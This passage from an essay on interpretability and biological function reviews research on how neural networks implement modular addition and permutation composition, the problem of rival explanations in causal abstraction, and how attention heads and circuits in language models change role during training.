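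Kim's main example of someone who credits selection too readily is Horace Barlow, who proposed efficient coding. Barlow first emphasised compression and decided decades later that redundancy mattered more, but he credited selection both times. Selection explains little if it could account equally well for a compressed code or a redundant one.

Drift is stronger in smaller populations, so it should be much stronger in vertebrates, whose effective population size Kim puts at 10,000 to 100,000, than in bacteria, where the figure is at least 100 million. Kim nevertheless reviews many efficient codes in the brain, mostly in the senses and in the control of movement, where strong drift might be expected to produce inefficient ones. Kim explains this by dividing an organism into levels. Genes and molecules can drift as long as the levels above them still work, whereas selection acts strongly on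 whatever deals directly with the environment. The crab's stomach rhythm, which many different sets of conductances can produce, fits this pattern. The proposal is plausible, but it predicts little without an independent way to decide how far a trait is from the environment. Grid cells, for example, could be expected to drift because they are deep in the brain, or to be under strong selection because they are important for finding the way home.

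Kim calls explanations of what a code is for "extremely useful", but concedes that neither approach can be falsified. If a code looks inefficient, researchers can always propose another goal for it, and they can attribute any trait to earlier events. Although he is right about the two approaches in general, particular explanations of either kind can fail. Belozersky and Spirin's comparison of RNA across species counted against Watson's holes, and the historical explanation of the yeast pump's third part would have failed if reconstructed proteins had shown that the part brought a new ability.

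When grid cells turned out not to be the most efficient code for position, theorists added path integration to the goal they attributed to the cells, just as Kim describes. The change was reasonable in this case. Neuroscientists had linked grid cells to path integration soon after discovering them, and the added requirement explains why the cells in a module share an orientation, which efficiency alone does not.

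None of this establishes why the lattice is hexagonal. Calculations show that hexagonal lattices encode position more precisely than other lattices, so selection might have favoured them for their precision. But in the hand-wired networks, hexagons arise from the pattern of excitation and inhibition between neurons, for much the same mathematical reason that targets with rings produce them. Selection could therefore have favoured a circuit that tracked position well, with the hexagons as a by-product. Deciding between these evolutionary histories would take evidence from related species or from inherited differences between animals, and training a network cannot supply that evidence.

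## Modular addition: several algorithms for one task

A network trained on a task that the brain performs won't necessarily use the brain's mechanism. Two artificial networks trained on the same task can also use different mechanisms, even when the task is simple arithmetic.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. With a modulus of p, the inputs are two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. There are only p² possible input pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

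### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got almost all of the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

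An engineer would probably split the task into adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is too large. The network does neither. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works with angles:

1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step from one number to the next goes.
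2. It combines the two points into a point at angle w(a + b), using the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and the matching one for sines.
3. It scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. If k is 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by one would score about −2.

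Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Simple formulas, each using a single frequency, describe 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons' activity with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

The ablations removed frequencies rather than neurons. Deleting any of the five from the output scores clearly raised the loss, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so what they removed had been interfering slightly. They also found ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that the network uses to compute its answer. The loss halved when they kept only these directions and rose to 5.27 when they removed only these, which is worse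 than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

They also followed the circuit through training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the training loss became steadily more dependent on the five frequencies, although the network still failed on new pairs. The circuit therefore formed well before grokking. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, later removed the memorised answers because they needed larger weights than the circuit did. This history suggests the circuit has something close to a selected-effect function.

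The trigonometric method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names the algorithm above "Clock" and reports that similar networks often use another, "Pizza". Both algorithms place a and b on a circle. Clock then adds their angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Pizza only averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them.

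Take modulus 7 and frequency 1, so that the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around the circle. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. The midpoints for the two pairs lie in the same direction from the centre, at about 231 degrees, but 5 and 4 are neighbours, so their midpoint is near the rim, while 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so theirs is near the centre. Clock's score for a candidate c is cos(w(a + b − c)), as before. Pizza's is

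|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| | 5 + 4 | 6 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: score for the correct answer, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock: lead over the best wrong answers, 1 and 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Pizza: score for the correct answer, 2 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Pizza: lead over the best wrong answers, 1 and 3 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Pizza still gives the right answer to 6 + 3, but a little noise could change it.

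The midpoint for 0 + 2, which also equals 2, lies at 51 degrees, directly opposite the other two. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle, which gives the algorithm its name. Treating opposite directions alike requires absolute values, and two neurons that replace negative totals with zero can together compute one. The midpoint's angle t is either half of w(a + b) or directly opposite that half, and the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to get from t to the full angle. This is easier for ordinary neurons than multiplication, which attention can do because its weights depend on the input.

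Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and in the other they fixed every attention weight at the same value. Two checks pointed to Pizza in the network with fixed attention:

- In Pizza, moving either number's point slightly has the same effect on a score, because only the average of the two matters. In Clock the effects usually differ. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.
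- The fixed-attention network's score for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as Pizza predicts. After the researchers reduced that network to a single circle, Pizza's formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its output and Clock's explained 75 per cent.

Both networks answer every question correctly when intact. With only three circles left, the ordinary network still got everything right, but the one with fixed attention fell to 91 per cent, and with one circle it fell to 33 per cent. Its errors were concentrated at particular values of a − b. The two networks performed differently when disturbed, as did the crab circuits when heated.

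Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. These mostly used Pizza below a threshold amount and Clock above it, and the threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks appeared to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

Clock and Pizza do not cover all the trained networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In the rest, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test for circles and left these networks for later study, so their clear division between two algorithms applies to a minority of the networks they trained.

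### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Clock and Pizza occur in different networks. In a sharper dispute, two teams thought they had found different algorithms in networks with the same design, trained on the same task.

The task is to combine permutations of five objects. A permutation is a way of rearranging the objects, and there are 120 of them. Doing one permutation and then another is equivalent to doing a single permutation, which the network has to identify. Permutations, like the numbers in modular addition, form what mathematicians call a group, because each element can be undone and the rule for combining them is associative. Unlike in modular addition, the order matters. Researchers still use this set-up. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs and tests them on the other 8,640.

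Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the trigonometric algorithm with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies groups by means of matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix, a square table of numbers, to each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by

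tr(ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when c = ab. In modular addition, ρ(a) is the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the original algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues' main network used two representations of the permutations. The "sign" is +1 if a permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices. The traces of these two explained 85 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and using them in place of the scores cut the loss on the test pairs by 70 per cent. They also reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and the product ρ(ab) in its neurons.

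Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of a permutation's sign. They noticed that most neurons respond to only a few broad facts about each permutation, such as where it sends the object in place 5. Of the 120 permutations, 24 leave that object where it is, and these form a subgroup, a smaller group within the group. Another 24 send it to place 1, another 24 to place 2, and so on. Each of these sets is a coset of the subgroup.

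One kind of neuron helps to determine whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The answer depends on just two facts: where the first permutation sends that object, and from which place the second permutation brings an object to place 1. The neuron adds one number for each fact:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation sends the object here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
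| Second permutation moves the object here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when the places match, so if the neuron fires, the combined permutation does not move object 5 to place 1. If it is silent, the total may be zero or negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative cases. There are 25 pairs of object and place to check, and ruling out the wrong ones identifies the permutation. The networks also used other subgroups in the same way.

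Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. Removing every neuron that did not respond to cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. They then tested the coset account by altering the networks. Under that account, reversing the signs of the numbers for both permutations should make no difference, because matching numbers still cancel. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they did this, but fell to zero when they reversed the signs for only one permutation. Replacing the neurons' usual function with an absolute value should help, because each neuron would then also fire for negative totals, and the loss did fall sharply. They argued that the representation-based account does not predict this improvement.

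Both accounts fit the output scores. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix equals the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one, so tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that eliminates answers by tracking where each object goes can therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues' evidence from the outputs could not have distinguished between these two mechanisms.

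### Testing an explanation by proof

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test of understanding. People who understand how a network works should be able to prove its accuracy more quickly than by trying every input.

The proof uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network. For each pair of inputs, a program calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the copy, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer. An explanation that leaves much unspecified gives a poor guarantee, because the program has to assume the worst about whatever is missing.

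Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. All were fully accurate, but the coset account could guarantee only 0 per cent accuracy for each. For instance, the account specifies that the numbers must cancel when the places match, but not how large the total must be when they don't. Wu and colleagues do not report a separate proof test of Chughtai and colleagues' account, but they object that it never explains how the neurons multiply the matrices. They also say that no earlier explanation yielded a useful guarantee on its own.

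The new explanation combines the two. In the standard representation, the matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each matrix rearranges the vectors exactly as its permutation rearranges the five objects. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, one for each input. Its response therefore depends on cosets and is built from the entries of a single representation, as the two earlier teams observed. Neurons covering all 25 pairs produce a combined score that depends only on how the candidate answer differs from the right one. A program can therefore check the idealised copy on a single input.

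Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that their networks learned the standard representation far more often than another with matrices of the same size. The explanation also accounts for this difference, because the other representation needs at least ten arrows, and so at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one.

The proofs gave near-perfect guarantees for roughly half of the networks and 0 per cent for most of the rest, with an average of 50.4 per cent. They took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. In many of the failures, Wu and colleagues found that the network actually departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

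A guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't prove the coset account false, because somebody has to turn the informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues admit that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But they also showed that the earlier evidence for the account was weak. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the account could not hold, the results went in the same direction as in the original experiments. Both earlier teams described the neurons correctly but claimed more than their evidence supported about how the neurons work together.

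### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile these findings by generalising cosets. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The numbers that meet the first condition are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and those that meet the second are 4, 9 and 14. Each of these sets is a coset, and the answer is 14, the only number in both.

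This does not work for prime moduli such as 59 or 113, which cannot be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together when placed around a circle at a given frequency. In arithmetic modulo 7, a neuron with frequency 1 might raise the scores of the answers 6, 0 and 1. At frequency 2, the order around the circle is different, and a neuron centred on 0 would raise the scores of 3, 0 and 4, so only 0 is in both sets. Real neurons raise the scores in the middle of each set more than those at its edges, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total score.

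This also suggests how many frequencies a network needs. For frequencies chosen at random, McCracken and colleagues prove that with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a share δ of the highest possible score, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus and ln the natural logarithm. For an even chance of a 10 per cent lead, four frequencies are enough when n is 59, and eight are enough when n is 5,900. In trained networks of several types, the number of frequencies did rise roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

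In both Clock and Pizza networks, most neurons just after the attention step responded to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, as the theory assumes. Replacing first-layer neurons with such waves usually left accuracy unchanged. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues' account has several limits. Later layers of deeper transformers need extra terms that multiply waves together. Networks with a single layer of neurons and no learned representation of the numbers use every available frequency rather than a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They tested only modular addition and present their claim about groups in general as a conjecture. For permutations, they rely on Stander and colleagues' coset account, which Wu and colleagues had found incomplete.

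McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. By this comparison, Clock and Pizza are different implementations of one abstract algorithm. The new account describes the networks at a more abstract level, somewhere between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, so it doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues' evidence.

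The more abstract description is informative, since it predicts how the number of frequencies grows and would be false of a network that had memorised its answers. It may also apply to some of the networks without clean circles, because plotting waves of different frequencies against one another produces complicated curves like some of those that Zhong and colleagues saw. But it cannot predict that 6 + 3 is a harder sum than 5 + 4 for one network and not for another. The difference between Clock and Pizza matters for predicting which answers will fail first when a network is damaged, but not for predicting how many frequencies it will need.

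### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal way of saying that a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. It requires a translation from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is then an abstraction of the network if changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In symbols,

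τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i),

where τ translates states and ω matches each change in the network to one in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, modulo 7. One algorithm first computes s = a + b and then adds c. Another first computes t = b + c and then adds a. The two always give the same answers, so researchers can't tell them apart by behaviour alone. To find out whether some part of the network holds s, they can use the kind of swap that InterpBench uses in training. For example, they record the part's activity while the network adds 4, 4 and 0, then insert that activity while the network adds 1, 2 and 3. The normal answer is 6. If the part holds s, the inserted value is 4 + 4 = 1, and the network should answer 1 + 3 = 4. If it holds t, the inserted value is 4 + 0 = 4, and the network should answer 1 + 4 = 5. Researchers repeat this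 for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

This is more informative than ablation because it tests what a part represents as well as whether the network depends on it. But other explanations might also pass the test.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) investigated this in networks that compute logical functions of a few true-or-false inputs. The networks were small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit. Starting from algorithms instead, they found that different algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the result as a many-to-many relationship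 between algorithms and circuits. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that the permitted evidence does not single out one answer.

When a function has so few inputs, rival explanations have few chances to make different predictions, so the ambiguity could be smaller for richer tasks. But some ambiguity remained even in the permutation networks, which had 14,400 possible inputs. A set of interventions that seemed to confirm the coset account gave similar results on a network that the account did not fit.

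Sutter and colleagues (2025) identified a deeper problem with the translation τ. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, a network can be matched to any algorithm for its task if τ can be any function, however complicated. In the example with three numbers, if a layer's activity differs for every set of inputs, a sufficiently complicated translation could recover all three inputs from that activity, compute a + b, and output the sum as the network's value for s. To make a swap, it could select whatever state of the layer leads to the answer that the algorithm predicts. The same method would work for t, so the match would be perfect even though the translation did the arithmetic.

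They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a language task the models could not do. An explanation that fits an untrained model as well as a trained one is no evidence of what the trained model has learned.

### Making the test harder to pass

The simplest remedy is to restrict the translation. Many researchers allow only linear ones, which multiply the neurons' activity by fixed numbers and add up the results. Nanda and colleagues meet this standard because they read the sines and cosines of w(a + b) from fixed directions in the neurons' activity. But if a network stores a variable in some other form, a linear translation will miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Running the same test on an untrained network at least gives a basis for comparison. If the algorithm fits that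 network too, the fit probably comes from the translation.

Compact proofs penalise complexity more directly. An explanation counts only if it makes the proof shorter than a check of every input, so a description of the network that merely contains the whole computation doesn't count. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary interventions have no such measure of simplicity. But even in tiny networks, their method gave a useful guarantee only about half the time.

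Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. For someone who wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible may be enough. That seems reasonable unless two such explanations make different predictions about a case that matters, which then has to be tested. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms predict the same answers for an intact network but different behavior for a damaged one.

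Sun and Toneva suggest asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, which is easier than identifying the algorithm a network uses. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering only components that don't contribute to the behaviour, then measure how well a linear map converts one network's internal activity into another's. If the two networks share an interpretation, a network should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network. The score is near 1 when this measure doesn't distinguish the two networks, and near 0 when each network always resembles its own variants more than the other network.

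They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sorted the list and two that looked for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that followed the same program scored high. Pairs that followed different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that matched a sorting network with a counting network scored 0.01. The scores therefore also reflected how similar different algorithms were.

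Next they compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that each family uses a consistent circuit for this task and that the two circuits differ. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Unexpectedly, two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that scores as equivalent.

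The method only partly avoids the problem of identifiability. To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to know which components lay outside its circuit, but Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that more than one circuit may qualify. Using linear translations to compare activity also brings back the question of how complex a translation should be. And a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm.

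Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction because they found that a definition without one led to absurd results. Whether Clock and Pizza count as equivalent would therefore depend on the level a researcher chooses.

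## Parts that change role while a language model is trained

Networks that combine numbers or permutations can get the same answers in different ways. A language model can also change how it does a task partway through training, with little change in its answers. Outside researchers can observe this because some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training.

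Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who look only at the finished model are liable to invent purposes for what they find. In her example, Europeans believed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg honoured the nesting bird, and that the bird fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. It was hard to see that the bird was being duped without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. Similarly, a pattern in a trained network might be a working part, a leftover from early training or a side effect that never did anything. As an easy precaution, Saphra proposed repeating any analysis of a finished model on several training checkpoints to see whether the explanation still makes sense.

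Saphra restated the argument in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), saying that most researchers ask how a model works while she asks why it works that way. In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Networks perform better if researchers stop these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. Saphra's approach is still unusual. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes the typical procedure as ablating heads in a fully trained model.

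### From copying words to recognising tasks

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", which an induction head would continue with "sat". It works together with another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head copies information about each word into the next position. The position of "sat" now also records that the previous word was "cat".
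2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that records "cat" as the previous word. It finds "sat" and gives it a high weight.
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which makes the model more likely to output it.

The same steps then produce "on", "the" and "mat". They also work on random strings, so the heads aren't just recalling common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this ability, called in-context learning, by comparing the loss at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) with the loss at the 50th. They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but acknowledged that their evidence for large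 models was mainly correlational.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival candidate, function vector heads. Suppose a prompt gives ten English words with their French translations and then an eleventh English word. The output of a function vector head represents the task, translating into French, rather than a word to copy. Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, a score for each role. For the induction score, they showed the model a random string twice and measured how much attention the head gave to the token that should come next. For the function vector score, they first recorded the head's average output ā on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and calculated

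S = P(y | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − P(y | shuffled prompt),

where P(y) is the model's probability for the right answer. A high score means that the head's output can supply the missing task.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vector scores. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads scored higher for induction than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Ablating the best induction heads could therefore also remove some function vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated each group while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads this way reduced accuracy on 19 tasks about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

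On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two teams used "in-context learning" to mean different capacities, so in Cummins's terms they gave functional analyses of different things, and their results conflict less than they seem to.

Yin and Steinhardt then looked at checkpoints of seven Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function vector heads had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

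Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never scored high for induction. The heads may instead still perform induction alongside something else, and have lower induction scores because they spread their attention more widely. Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations are evidence against this, because removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still hurt performance. But they spared only the heads in the top 2 per cent for induction, so many of the heads they removed could have been doing some induction. A better test, which they leave to future work, would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function vector heads still develop.

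In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models need the heads that remain induction heads in order to copy nonsense, while a second kind of induction head copies whole words by meaning. When they ablated the first kind, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads kept their role throughout training in a model with only 14 million weights.

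### A strategy that appears and fades

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces a change of role in much more detail, using a transformer with two layers of eight heads each. The network was given two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. Each kind of character had the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the matching example or memorise the labels of all 12,800 kinds.

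The network first learned to copy. It later switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it remembered the right label and looked for it among the two labels shown, regardless of which character it was next to. Singh and colleagues told the strategies apart by swapping the labels of the two examples. A network that copies gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the label from training.

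The induction heads in the second layer stayed much the same through the switch, while the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous position to attending to their own. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer. The networks behaved almost as before, except those from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

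Singh and colleagues investigated why the network learned to copy at all, given that it later stopped copying. They trained another network on data where each character's label kept changing, so that only copying would work. Surprisingly, it learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original data. An earlier period of copying might have shaped that layer, so they also tried second layers from a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. Layers from the middle of that network's training helped, while earlier and later ones did not. Developing the hybrid therefore builds parts that copying can use, so copying needs less additional learning.

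They summarised this in a small mathematical model, in which gradient descent minimises

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) · ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖².

The letters a to d are lists of numbers to learn, the stars mark target values, and multiplying lists means taking every product of their entries. The lists b and c represent the shared second layer, while a and d represent the first layer's contributions to copying and to the hybrid. The last term penalises having copying and the hybrid at once. When μ is above zero, only the hybrid can reduce the loss to zero, but d takes longer to learn than a because it is longer. In simulations, copying appeared first and then faded, as it had in the network.

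The model also implies that copying should last if it is as good as the hybrid (μ = 0). Singh and colleagues made copying easier by using the same drawing in the example and the question, instead of two drawings of the same character. Copying then persisted, and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network either. This successful prediction is good evidence for their explanation, at least for this task.

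### Attention to grammar in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads attend mostly to a word's grammatical neighbours. If the hidden word is "nests", for example, one head might attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly". Earlier research had found that removing such heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is weak evidence that BERT needs them, because a network may fail to recover from losing a part only because its other parts have adjusted to it.

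They trained BERT from several random starting points. Each time, attention to grammatical neighbours appeared abruptly as the loss began to fall steeply. Soon afterwards, the model suddenly improved on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. To find out whether the improvement depended on the attention pattern, they changed the loss to

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j),

where L₀ is the usual loss and γ(i, j) is the highest attention weight between two grammatically connected words. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the results were as follows (GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks):

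| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | GLUE average | BLiMP average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. That seems too strong. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed model kept most of its grammatical ability. The penalty also discourages every head from attending to a word's grammatical neighbours, so the model may have done worse because it got less information from those words, whether or not it needed specialised heads. Encouraging the pattern didn't improve the model's grammar and made its predictions of hidden words much worse.

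The last row suggests why the pattern might help at one stage and hinder at another. When Chen and colleagues suppressed it, the loss dropped at around step 6,000, earlier than usual, apparently because the model had found another useful strategy. They think that attending to grammatical neighbours is a simple strategy that normally crowds out this alternative early in training. Brief suppression lets the alternative start developing earlier, and the grammatical pattern still forms afterwards. After longer suppression, the pattern never rose suddenly, and models performed worst when the penalty ended while the alternative was emerging. The benefit of brief suppression was small, however, and was no longer statistically significant after longer training.

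### Stable behaviour, changing parts

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The task has an obvious functional decomposition. The model must register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry this information to the position before the verb, and choose the matching form. The models learned to do this within 2,000 steps, less than 2 per cent of their training. The largest model, with a billion weights, was 99 per cent accurate at that point and 95 per cent at the end.

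Its parts changed much more. Two attention heads carried the information early in training, and a different one did so later. Some neurons remained important throughout but began sending their information through the new head. The circuit also shrank, and by the end 18 neurons and one head performed most of its function. Yao and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a circuit's algorithm can stay the same during training while its components change. Multiple realisability, which in crabs occurs between animals, can therefore also occur within one network over time. The three sub-tasks described the model correctly at both step 2,000 and step 143,000, but a list of the heads involved at the earlier step would have been wrong by the later one.

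*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) followed three heads in the same layer on another task. One contributed early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and the third still helped at the end of training. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the model's result.

Other researchers track features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. They use a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the activity at several checkpoints with one shared list of features, because separate lists would be hard to compare. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features were already present in the random starting weights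 and later faded, so training can't have built them for any purpose. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and lasted for most of training. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before those that mark where a phrase like "near the desk" ends. During training, three features in turn contributed most to the choice of verb.

A feature can also lose its importance and regain it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated the effect E of removing each feature at three checkpoints and calculated each checkpoint's share,

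|E_c| / (|E₁| + |E₂| + |E₃|).

A feature that detects the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55 after a billion tokens of training, 0.10 after 4 billion and 0.34 after 286 billion. These shares show when a feature mattered most, but not how much it mattered, so a feature with a large share at one checkpoint may still have had little effect there.

### How well the biological terms fit

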